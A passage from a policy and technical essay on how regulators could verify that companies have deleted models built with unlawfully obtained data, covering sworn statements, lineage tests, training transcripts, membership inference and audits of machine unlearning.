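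Still, the case shows that public pressure can get a statement from a company that the settlement didn't cover. If the statement is false, Clarifai will have misled a federal agency or a member of Congress, and its military contracts give it another reason to avoid that.

### How much a sworn statement is worth

The best argument for relying on sworn statements is that the person who signs one can be prosecuted for lying. Perjury is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A chief executive who lies to save a model risks that sentence, even though most of the benefit goes to the shareholders.

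Keeping a secret model would also require other people to stay quiet. At Paravision, more than 30 people had signed for a copy of the order by May 2022, so a manager who found an old model would have known that the company wasn't supposed to have it. A former employee with a grievance could report it. But the order only required the company to give copies to managers and other senior staff, which may not have covered an engineer who looks after the backups.

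The financial penalty is less reliable. Take Model A, the hypothetical face recognition system worth $20 million, and suppose its developer keeps the model despite an order to delete it. If the FTC finds out after three years, the maximum penalty at the 2021 rate is about $48 million, and the developer also loses the model. Leaving aside the risk of prison, keeping it is worthwhile on average if the chance of discovery is below

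20 / (20 + 48) ≈ 29 percent.

A court could impose much less than the maximum, in which case the developer would accept an even higher risk.

Much therefore depends on the chance of discovery, and the OkCupid case is discouraging. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and Match had taken extensive steps since September 2014 to conceal the transfer, and had tried to obstruct its investigation. When a news story revealed that Clarifai had obtained large OkCupid datasets, OkCupid told the media and its users that it was not involved with the company. The FTC opened its investigation after a *New York Times* article in 2019, five years after the transfer, and took almost seven more years to reach a settlement. The transfer had left emails and a second company knew about it, whereas an employee might copy a model to a private disk without leaving emails or involving another company.

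It is also odd to rely on Everalbum's word, because the FTC had accused the company of breaking a promise to delete photos. Under the settlement, the company had to confirm another deletion. The threat of prosecution makes that confirmation more credible than the earlier promise, but it is still the company's own account.

Perjury law doesn't help much with honest mistakes, because a false statement is perjury only if the person making it doesn't believe it. A company may have checkpoints in cloud storage, on old backups and on researchers' laptops. Ring's chief executive may rely on experts when certifying that the company has complied with the order. If those experts overlook a backup, the company has violated the order, but the chief executive hasn't lied and the FTC has no reason to suspect anything.

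The FTC sometimes investigates a company again many years after an order. Its 2023 case against Rite Aid, for example, partly concerned violations of a 2010 order. But poor data security can come to light when hackers steal customers' records, whereas an unused model on a company's server causes no such incident.

The FTC could have relied less on the companies' word by using a procedure already in its orders. The Ring and Rite Aid orders provide for an independent assessor who may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC could have added a sentence to each order requiring the assessor to review the deletion. The company would have had to give the assessor a list of every affected model that identified its training data, the location of each copy and the date of erasure. The assessor could then have compared the list with storage records and interviewed the engineers.

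An assessor would add to the cost, which matters more for a small company like Everalbum than for an Amazon subsidiary. Requiring the same list in the sworn statement would be cheaper. The signer would then have to make specific claims, and an employee who knew of a model missing from the list could see that the statement was false. The FTC could also require the company to prove that it had complied, as the CNIL did when it penalized Clearview for sending no proof.

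## Whether an outsider can verify that a model was destroyed

If a regulator made a company prove that it had deleted its models, the company would have to support four separate claims.

| Claim | How it could be false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The company identified every model built with the data | A research team trained a model that nobody listed | Dataset and training records |
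| It erased every copy | A checkpoint remains on an old backup | Storage logs, inspection, interviews |
| It included derived models | A newer product learned from the old model's outputs | Tests of whether one model descends from another |
| It rebuilt nothing from what remained | Engineers trained the replacement on leftover embeddings | Records of how the company trained the replacement |

### Proof of absence

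The claim that no copies remain is the hardest to support. A copy could be anywhere, so no single finding can prove the claim, though one leftover file would disprove it. Suppose two companies erase a model from all their servers, but an engineer at one of them has a copy on a disk at home. An examiner who tests the servers will get the same results at both companies. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because the examiner never sees the disk. The copy could even fit on a cheap memory stick, since a language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 GB. Face recognition models are usually much smaller.

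The same problem arises with training data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes records from the store it uses to repeat a model's training, but notes that this doesn't prove the records are gone from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

An examiner can at least search the known servers for exact copies. A program can compute a hash of any file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. If the company recorded a hash of each model before deleting it, the examiner can look for files with the same hash. This would find a forgotten backup but not a derived model. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that the hash no longer matches after any change to the weights, and even brief further training changes them.

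### Training records and transcripts

Dataset lists and training logs are the best evidence of which models a company built with the data, but the company writes them itself. It can make later changes detectable by keeping a ledger in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes such a ledger for training and notes that checking it shows that the records are intact and traceable, but not that the training happened as recorded. The check would not reveal that an engineer had entered the wrong dataset in the first place.

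A verifier has to repeat some of the training to test whether it happened as recorded. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the recorded steps from each one, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't be identical, because hardware introduces small differences. The method was meant to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else claimed as their own.

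In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) applied the method to checking which data produced a given model, which is closer to what a regulator would ask. They called the developer's record of data, code and checkpoints a training transcript. They also found a check that takes less computation. A model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should do best on the data that the transcript lists immediately before it. Running their new checks on 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

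This check can't find data that the developer left out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Repeating the training can find it, but only in the segments that the verifier repeats. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 of them, chosen at random. If the developer used undeclared data in 100 segments, the verifier has a better than 99 percent chance of repeating at least one. If the developer used it in only 10, the chance is about 40 percent. Choi and colleagues accept that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. This is a serious gap for FTC orders, because they cover any model developed even "in part" with the data.

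Newer methods of checking require less computation and are harder to evade. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use a program that runs alongside training and signs a record of every update, with compact fingerprints of the weights and the data. It also repeats a random sample of updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, repeating 1 percent of updates caught undeclared data almost every time, provided there was enough of it to poison the model. With the program running, training across two processors took at most 19 percent longer. A verifier can also ask whether the developer used a particular piece of data. The guarantee assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the signing program, which runs on the developer's own computers.

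*SciCheck* (2026) reduces what the developer has to store. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to all the checkpoints from that pass. A random draw then decides which segments a verifier will check, and the developer can delete the checkpoints that aren't needed for those checks. In principle, cryptography could replace these spot checks with a mathematical proof that the whole computation was correct. But *OVIG* (2026), which presents another method based on repeating parts of the training, notes that such proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models.

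All the methods that rely on repeating the training are hard to use in deletion cases, because the verifier needs the training data and at least some checkpoints, which the order requires the company to destroy. The company also has to keep records during training, so these methods can't check a model that was trained without such records. They are more useful for checking the replacement model, whose data the company may lawfully keep. For example, a training transcript would have let an examiner test Paravision's account of how it trained its newer products.

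Even a complete transcript might miss a derived model. If the replacement learned from synthetic faces, the transcript would contain the images but wouldn't necessarily show which model had generated them. The company may also object to handing its data, code and weights to an outsider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rival states facing the same objection repeat parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. A regulator and a company could do the same.

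### Testing whether one model descends from another

Lineage tests compare two models directly, so they don't depend on the company's records. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents one that uses multiple-choice questions. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a connection than shared right answers, because two good models often give the same right answers anyway.

Zhang and colleagues build a fingerprint of the original model from a pool of 3,000 exam questions. They keep 40 that the model answers wrongly, confidently, and the same way even when the options are reordered. They also prefer questions that an unrelated model answers differently. They then ask the suspect model these 40 questions and count how often it gives the original's answers. In one example, a model derived from the original matched it on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10, about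 what random guessing among four options would produce.

They tested the method on 56 public language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Comparing 14 original models with all the others gave 770 pairs, of which 98 were related through further training, merging, compression or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, the test caught 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 percent). An examiner needs only the suspect model's written answers, but building the fingerprint requires the probabilities that the original model assigns to each option. A regulator would therefore have to arrange the fingerprinting before the company deletes the original.

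*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes an earlier test, designed partly for a similar situation, in which a privacy audit finds a problem with a model and an organization has to find everything its teams have built on it. The test gives the original model and a suspected derivative the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next word. It then checks whether they agree more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated models. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived ones, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived.

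The test's accuracy depends heavily on the unrelated models used for comparison. With only four, chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the flags were correct. Two medical models may agree because both specialize in medicine, so the comparison should include other medical models. The test also did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where it caught only 19.4 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Many of those comparisons used a plain prompt for one model and a chat format for the other. An examiner can't assume that a published error rate will hold in a particular inspection.

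Tests that compare weights can be more accurate. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs, even when a developer had trained the derived model on another 750 billion tokens. But their test detects only whether two models started from the same random weights, so it classifies a distilled model as independent of the model it was distilled from. Thakur and Khoury's weight test has the same limit, and it can't show which of two related models came first.

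These limits could lead an examiner to suspect a lawful model or miss one that an order covers. Suppose a company built its old model by further training a public model on unlawful photos, then built a lawful replacement from the same public model. A weight test would correctly show that the two are related, even though the unlawful photos had not influenced the replacement. If the company had instead trained a new model from scratch on the old one's outputs, a weight test would show no connection, though an order like Rite Aid's would probably cover the new model.

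Behavioural tests can help identify distilled models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found a signal of distillation in two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model and in all twelve models examined that other developers had made by training those two further. Because all fourteen descended from R1, the result bears on how often the test misses distilled models, not on how often it wrongly flags others. The audit described in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) requires the auditor to question both the original model and the suspect, so someone would have to record the original's answers before it was deleted.

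Most of this research is on language models, while the best-known FTC orders concerned face recognition. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) includes image models. Its test scored a true descendant higher than a false one 99.9 percent of the time for one family of image classifiers and 95.2 percent for another. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on commercial face recognition models.

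A company could defeat some lineage tests by disguising a model's origin. Zhang et al. and Nikolić et al. both assume that the company doesn't try to do this.

### Hardware, inspections and interviews

Some processors can issue a signed statement about themselves, called an attestation. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's version establishes that the chip is genuine and identifies the firmware and driver it is running. An examiner could use it to confirm that a test ran on an unmodified machine, but it doesn't list the models the company being examined has stored.

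More ambitious uses are still in development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers attestation better suited to limited tasks on a single chip than to training a large model across a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that would occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and estimated in 2025 that such chips were one to five years away. Their logs could reveal that somebody was still running a supposedly deleted model, but only on the chips that kept logs.

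An on-site inspection shows what is on particular machines on a particular day. It is more useful if the examiner can compare what is on the machines with records that the company didn't create for the inspection. For example, if a cloud provider billed the company for 40 terabytes of storage and the company's inventory accounts for 25, the examiner can ask about the other 15.

Interviews can reveal copies that an inspection of the machines on site would miss. An engineer may remember sending a model to a university partner or putting a checkpoint on a laptop. But interviews only work if people know where the copies went and are willing to say so. The FTC can already interview willing staff under the Everalbum order, but it would learn more if it had a list of models to ask about.

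### A hypothetical inspection

Suppose a company reports that it has deleted a model and everything derived from it. An examiner finds 200 models on its servers, 5 of which are undeclared derived models. The examiner has a fingerprint of the deleted model and a lineage test that catches 95 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, the test will produce

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct flags

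and

195 × 0.01 = 1.95 false alarms.

The examiner will usually have six or seven models to investigate, about two of which will not be derived models. If the test's errors are independent, the chance of catching all five derived models is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. At Stemma's rate of 87.8 percent, it would be about 52 percent.

An honest company with 200 models would also get two false alarms on average, with an 87 percent chance of at least one. If the company had deleted ten models instead of one, the examiner would make 2,000 comparisons and could expect about 20 false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for a model's training records. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

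The calculation covers only the 200 models on the servers, so its results would be the same if employees had ten more copies at home.

### Weights that have left the company

Whether a deletion order can reach a model outside the company depends on how the company supplied the model. If customers send their inputs to the company's servers, the company can switch the model off. If the company delivered the model as software, each customer has a copy, and the company can usually only ask them to delete it, as Rite Aid had to ask its vendors.

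Publishing a model's weights makes it practically impossible to recall every copy. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft released under an open licence and quickly withdrew because it hadn't tested the model for toxic outputs. By then, people had downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not revoke their licences.

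Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that a developer could revoke. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the revocation notice, and users would have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to stop using the model. Gagnon and colleagues concede that the licence files alone probably wouldn't make every user comply. Such a licence also wouldn't help with models that developers have already published under ordinary open licences.

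A regulator could at least search for public copies and descendants of the model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has nearly three million repositories, and they cite a finding that more than 60 percent of the models there have no documented parent. Their tool fingerprints a model's weights by reading a small part of the file, which takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The benchmark is small, and the tool can't detect distillation. Scanning three million models at two minutes each would take more than 11 years over one connection, so a regulator would need many connections or a shortlist.

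If the model was published, the company could also erase every copy it owns and download the model again the next day. The order should therefore also ban the company from using the model or anything derived from it. A ban on use is easier to check than the absence of copies, because an examiner can test whether the company's products derive from the old model.

### What an order could require

Most useful tests need something from the original model, so an examiner has to collect evidence before the company deletes the model. A company may begin deleting as soon as it signs a settlement, so its inventory of affected models should be due by then. Besides each model's training data and storage locations, the inventory could list its parent model, everyone who had received a copy, and a hash of its weights.

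The order could then appoint an outside examiner to take fingerprints before the deletion and to test the company's models afterwards, on dates the company doesn't know in advance. Zhang and colleagues needed about four and a half minutes to build a fingerprint and 38 seconds to check a suspect model, so an examiner could check 200 similar models in just over two hours. Investigating the flagged models would take longer. The examiner would also need access to all the company's models.

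The company also has to preserve its logs for longer than the five years Everalbum's order required. A better clause would require it to keep the inventory, the storage logs and the replacement's training records until the order expires. For new models, the clause could require the company to commit to its checkpoints during training and keep a random sample, as in *SciCheck*.

An examiner can keep this evidence without keeping the model. Stemma's fingerprint is a list of questions and answers. The fingerprints that Bin Adil and Aamir use take up about 1.5 MB, a ten-thousandth of the size of a model with 7 billion weights and far too little data to rebuild the model. For a face recognition model, an examiner could perhaps store the embeddings it produces for an agreed set of lawful photos, and later check whether a new model's embeddings are suspiciously similar.

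A company could also keep part of its training log. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a language model processed its training data to test whether another model was trained independently of it. The test can use only the part of that order the developer is willing to disclose, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The company could therefore delete the unlawful data and still give an examiner a way to recognize models derived from the original, though the test is fairly expensive to run.

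The deletion clause would need an exception for evidence such as model fingerprints and logs. Rite Aid had to delete any data derived from shoppers' images. Read literally, that could include a fingerprint of a model trained on those images. The exception should be narrow, because logs can contain personal data too. *Unlearning at Scale* warns that even a record's identifier may conflict with a deletion policy if it reveals who the record was about.

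Regulators have few precedents for such a clause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what a company must preserve when someone halts an AI system. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system. A deletion order could give an examiner the same right and require the company to provide the evidence before it erases anything.

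## Whether unlearning can be verified

Unlearning, unlike deletion, leaves a model that an examiner can query, compare with other models and test for traces of the forget set. But a clean result could mean either that no traces remain or that the test missed them.

### What any test can detect

Lin and colleagues work out how often an examiner can catch incomplete unlearning. In their setup, the examiner receives a model and must decide whether the company trained it without the forget set, or trained it on the forget set and then applied an unlearning method.

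Any test divides the possible models into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set R. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that retraining without the forget set produces a model in R. The detection rate, t, is the probability that unlearning does. Applied to R, the first inequality of the (ε, δ) standard for approximate unlearning gives

t ≤ e^ε × f + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the limit is 2.718 × 1 percent, or about 2.7 percent. Even an examiner with the full weights and unlimited computing power would miss more than 97 percent of the unlearned models.

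This limit protects the people in the forget set because it also applies to an attacker, but it makes it harder for a regulator to tell how well a company unlearned. If the company had reached ε = 0.1 instead of 1, the limit would be 1.1 percent instead of 2.7 percent, and an examiner would need hundreds of separate unlearning runs to detect the difference.

An examiner can use the same formula to disprove a company's claim about ε. If δ is zero, a test that flags a fraction t of unlearned models with a false alarm rate of f shows that ε is at least ln(t/f). For example, if a test flags 20 percent of unlearned models with a 1 percent false alarm rate, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3, and the company has not met a promise of ε = 1.

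A test can't confirm a claim in the same way. A test that ignores the model and flags 1 percent of models at random also flags 1 percent of the unlearned models, so the formula gives ε ≥ ln 1 = 0. This bound holds for every method, including doing nothing.

### An audit that puts a number on ε

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) applies this principle in a working audit. In each run, the researchers trained a model on a random half of a pool of data, along with other data, and then unlearned that half. They never trained the model on the rest of the pool. The auditor knew the training and unlearning procedures, the starting weights and the order of the data, and had to guess from the finished model which part of the pool had been used in training. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor would do no better than chance. If the auditor does reliably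 better, the result gives a minimum value for ε with 95 percent confidence.

Methods without a valid proof did badly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. ε was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent on the forget set and at least 81.5 for further training on the retained data, values too high to be useful as guarantees. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method based on the Newton step. Its proof assumes an error surface with a single lowest point, which the tested network did not have. A company could have cited that proof to call its unlearning "certified", and only an examiner who checked the assumption or ran an audit would have found the problem.

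Gradient ascent did much better on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, where the minimum for ε was 0.17. A good result on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on another.

The clean results are harder to interpret. One method with a valid proof scored about 0 even when the researchers set its target ε to 100,000, which is too high to guarantee anything. Either the method removed far more than it guaranteed or the audit was too weak to find what was left. On simpler problems, where the researchers expected the audit to come closer to the guarantee, the gap was smaller but didn't disappear. In a linear regression task with a guaranteed ε of 100, the audit could show only that ε was at least 2.3. A regulator who took 2.3 as a measurement of ε might greatly underestimate it.

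The other obstacle is the amount of training an audit requires. For the unlearning methods without a proof, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate the audit and ten more to carry it out. That is feasible for a small image classifier, but not for a large language model, whose developer chooses unlearning because retraining even once is too expensive.

### Why the weights can't prove it

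Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that inspecting the finished weights can't prove unlearning, because different data can produce the same weights. Similarly, the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 have an average of 10, and so do 9, 10 and 11. Someone given only the average can't tell whether 30 was one of the numbers.

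Neural networks have a similar problem. Each training step usually averages over a batch of examples, and two different batches can move the weights by almost the same amount. Thudi and colleagues prove that such pairs of batches exist for the standard training method, however small a difference the verifier tolerates.

Suppose two Everalbum users had uploaded the same group photo and only one later asked for its deletion. A model trained on either copy would have the same weights. Compliance would depend on which copy the company had used, which the weights could not show.

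Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can verifiably claim only that it carried out a particular procedure, designed so that outsiders can examine it. This applies to certified unlearning too, because a value of ε describes a procedure. An examiner can't use it to judge a model without knowing that the company used that procedure. Training transcripts can help, but a transcript that fits the weights isn't conclusive, since other data might fit them equally well. A dishonest provider may pass some checks, so an examiner shouldn't rely on any single one.

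Later research gives more reason to think that false training records can be detected. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a verifier can easily detect the known kinds, because the recorded data doesn't reproduce the model's updates closely enough. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) help explain this by proving that data able to imitate a deleted record is extremely rare, first for linear regression and one-layer networks and then under more general assumptions. A company would have to use examples so unusual that a statistical check of the training data could identify them. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has tested it in a regulator's inspection.

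Cryptography may offer stronger evidence once its proofs take less computation for large models. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that could let a company show, without revealing its data, that it followed the agreed unlearning procedure. It also adds defences against false records.

Another response is to change what the examiner tests. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, since the examiner doesn't have that model. It replaces them with a statistical condition on the unlearned model's outputs, which an examiner can check directly. Such a test is more useful for an order about what a model reveals than for one about data the company had no right to use.

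### Testing for membership

Most tests of unlearning rely on membership inference, which estimates whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text slightly better if they have trained on it. But any model will predict a nursery rhyme more accurately than a list of serial numbers, so a low error alone is weak evidence that the model trained on the text. The best tests therefore compare the model's error with the errors of reference models, some trained with the record and some without it.

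Researchers often summarize a test's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

For large language models, even tests that use a lot of computation do not do much better than chance. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well one of the strongest known tests works. With 128 reference models for each attack, the AUC (0.5 is chance) stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about 1 billion. Training a small model on each example twice instead of once made records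 easier to detect, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests that need less computation on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developer published all the training data. The best test reached an average AUC of 0.68. Accuracy improved as the models grew from 1 to 13 billion weights, but not from 13 to 32 billion. The kind of data affected accuracy more than the stage of training at which the model processed it, and curated maths problems were by far the easiest to detect.

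These tests often fail to detect records that are certainly in the training data. If a test finds no sign of some records after a company has unlearned them from a large language model, it might have found none before the unlearning either. An examiner should therefore run the same test on the original model first.

### The comparison data

A membership test also needs records that were not in the training data but otherwise resemble those that were. Some earlier benchmarks used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training records and text from after 2023 for comparison. A program can separate these by looking for recent events, without using the model. Shi and colleagues matched their two groups by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality, until a program given only the words did no better than chance. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some tests shifted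 by as much as 0.42. *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that the reported success of membership tests on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers built the comparison groups.

It also points out that testing a whole dataset is much easier than testing one record, which helps with orders that cover data in bulk. Take the AUC of 0.553 that Hayes and colleagues found for their largest model. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to averages about 0.19 standard deviations apart, too little to say anything about one record. But with 1,000 records in each group, the standard error of the difference is

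√(2/1000) ≈ 0.045

standard deviations. The gap is then more than four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

A slight mismatch between the groups would produce the same gap, so an examiner investigating an app like Ever would need photos that the company had never used for training but that came from the same users and period as the training photos. The company could provide these by setting aside a random sample of its data before training, but few companies have a reason to do so unless a regulator requires it.

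*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and that a reworded training text may still contain someone's sensitive information without matching the original record. A test for exact records could therefore clear a model that had learned the same private facts from a paraphrase.

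Membership tests work far better on models that a company has fine-tuned on a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. The test uses only the words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, and measures whether fine-tuning still made the right word more likely. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it caught 66.3 percent of the Wikipedia passages used in training at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 17.5 percent for the previous best method.

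The test's result depends heavily on how the company fine-tuned the model. On a set of news articles, the test identified 82.6 percent of the training records when fine-tuning had changed all of GPT-2's weights. It identified only 1.5 percent when the researchers had used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and trains a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. An examiner could therefore find almost no training records because the company had used LoRA, even if no data had been unlearned.

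### *Deletion You Can Check*

The most careful recent attempt to design an audit is the November 2026 paper by Gulati and Wunder, which separates six questions that evaluations of unlearning often mix up. They tested three common unlearning methods, and none succeeded on the comparison they had validated.

| Question | What the examiner wants to know |
|---|---|
| Current membership | Can a test still tell the deleted records from similar records that the company never used? |
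| Deletion history | Does the change from the old model to the new one reveal which records the company removed? |
| Targeted shift | Did the model move towards the retrained one on the deleted records without changing much on the others? |
| Model utility | Does the model still predict other text well? |
| Detector capability | How reliably can a test pick out the deleted records? |
| Detector access | Which models and other information does the test need? |

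Their experiments used two language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, and two collections of text, one of scientific abstracts and one of passages from books. For each combination of model and collection, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 records, then produced a retrained reference model by repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of those records. They ran the whole procedure three times with different random choices.

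Before judging any unlearning method, they checked the membership test on the retrained models. These models had never been fine-tuned on the 200 records, so a sound test should have produced an AUC close to 0.5. The AUC was 0.47 for both models on the scientific abstracts, but on the books it was 0.122 for one model and 0.257 for the other. An AUC far below 0.5 is as suspicious as one far above it, because reversing the scores would separate the two groups. On the books, the test would therefore have rejected a model that had never been fine-tuned on the records.

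The likely cause was that the benchmark took its comparison passages from different books, which the original model had probably not processed in its earlier training. When Gulati and Wunder switched to unused passages from the same pool as the deleted records, one model's score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the first result and tried it on only that model, so it supports their explanation but does not prove it.

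They then set three requirements that a single copy of the unlearned model had to meet. The membership score had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's error on the deleted records had to move at least half as far as retraining had moved it, while its error on the retained records could change by no more than a fifth of that distance. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, could rise by no more than 10 percent. The retrained models met all three requirements on the scientific abstracts in each of the three repetitions.

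Gradient ascent shows why one measure is not enough. In four of seven settings, it produced an average membership score close to chance, which many evaluations would count as success. But perplexity on the retained text had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. The membership scores were close to chance because the models could no longer predict much text of any kind.

Averages were misleading too. One milder setting met the requirements for targeted shift and perplexity on average over three repetitions, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. If a company had reported only the averages, they would not have accurately described any of the three models.

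The results cover small models, one form of LoRA and data added in a final round of fine-tuning, so they don't show that the three methods always fail or that every request requires retraining. Gulati and Wunder propose retraining for a representative set of cases to check that the audit works, then using the audit on cheaper methods. A company that can afford to retrain in a given case can use the retrained model instead.

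### What an examiner with both models can see

A chatbot user can only study the current model's answers, but a regulator could also demand the model from before the deletion and measure how much the error on each record changed. Removing a record usually raises the model's error on that record more than on the records that remain.

This comparison worked very well in Gulati and Wunder's experiments with retrained models. The two best tests that used it had AUCs above 0.99, while a test that used only the new model did worse. The simpler of the two best tests took less than a tenth of a second per record.

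Even so, if deletions are rare, a flagged record may well be one that was never deleted. Gulati and Wunder estimate that if one record were deleted for every 100 that remained, between 36.5 and 79.3 percent of the flags would be correct. Incorrect flags matter less for a regulator that already has a list of the records its order covers.

The comparison also can't show that no influence from the records remains. It can only show that the company did something to the right records, which is enough to catch a company that did nothing.

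This comparison requires the company to keep the old model until the examiner has finished. An order would need to allow for that, and then require the company to delete the old model. Anyone inside the company who obtained both versions could also work out whose records it had removed, and that information may be sensitive.

### A model of the auditor and the company

Regulators also have to decide how much to spend on inspections. *Governing AI Forgetting*, by Lin and colleagues (February 2026), treats this as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses ε, and a larger value preserves more of the model's accuracy but makes a fine more likely. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, without knowing ε. Each inspection costs c, and the company pays a fine p if the auditor finds a problem in any of them.

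They assume that the auditor always has the best possible test, that the inspections are independent, and that the auditor knows how unlearning affects the model's accuracy. In the main version, the chance of catching the company is

1 − e^(−mε).

The auditor wants the largest difference between expected fines and the cost of inspection, which gives

m = ln(pε/c)/ε,

or no inspections if ε is below c/p. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1, the auditor carries out about 7.4 inspections when ε is 0.14, but only 3 when it is 1. Poor unlearning is easier to detect, so the auditor needs fewer attempts.

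In their main result, unlearning reduces the model's accuracy more as the share of data to be removed grows, so the company unlearns less thoroughly. If fines are high and the share is already large, the auditor should inspect less often as the share grows further. They also find that an auditor does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance, though this can weaken unlearning when the auditor cares much more about the budget than about compliance.

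However, the paper's formula overstates the chance of detection. The (ε, δ) standard has two inequalities, and the paper uses only one of them to calculate the detection rate. With ε = 1 and 1 percent false alarms, that one allows a rate of up to 64 percent. The other, which gives the limit at the start of this section, allows only 2.7 percent. At that lower rate, three inspections would catch the company about 8 percent of the time, while the paper's formula gives 95 percent.

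The difference changes the auditor's decision. With a 2.7 percent chance of detection, an inspection that costs 1 brings in an expected fine of 0.54, so an auditor concerned only with the budget wouldn't inspect. Weak unlearning is still easier to catch in general, but a regulator shouldn't use the formula to plan its inspections.

The independence of repeated tests is also doubtful, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If a test misses a trace in a model because the comparison data is poor, a repeat on the same model will probably miss it too. Their experiments used a digit classifier with 7,850 weights, which would take very little time to retrain.

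### When forgotten material returns

A model can pass every test during an audit and later regain information that unlearning seemed to have removed. One cause is compression. Companies often save memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.5, the same as it would have been without unlearning.

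*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much unlearned knowledge returns when a language model is compressed. After unlearning with methods designed to protect their other abilities, the models kept 21 percent of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers compressed the models to 4 bits per weight, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values, the figure rose to 83 percent. These unlearning methods tend to change the weights very little, so rounding easily erases the changes.

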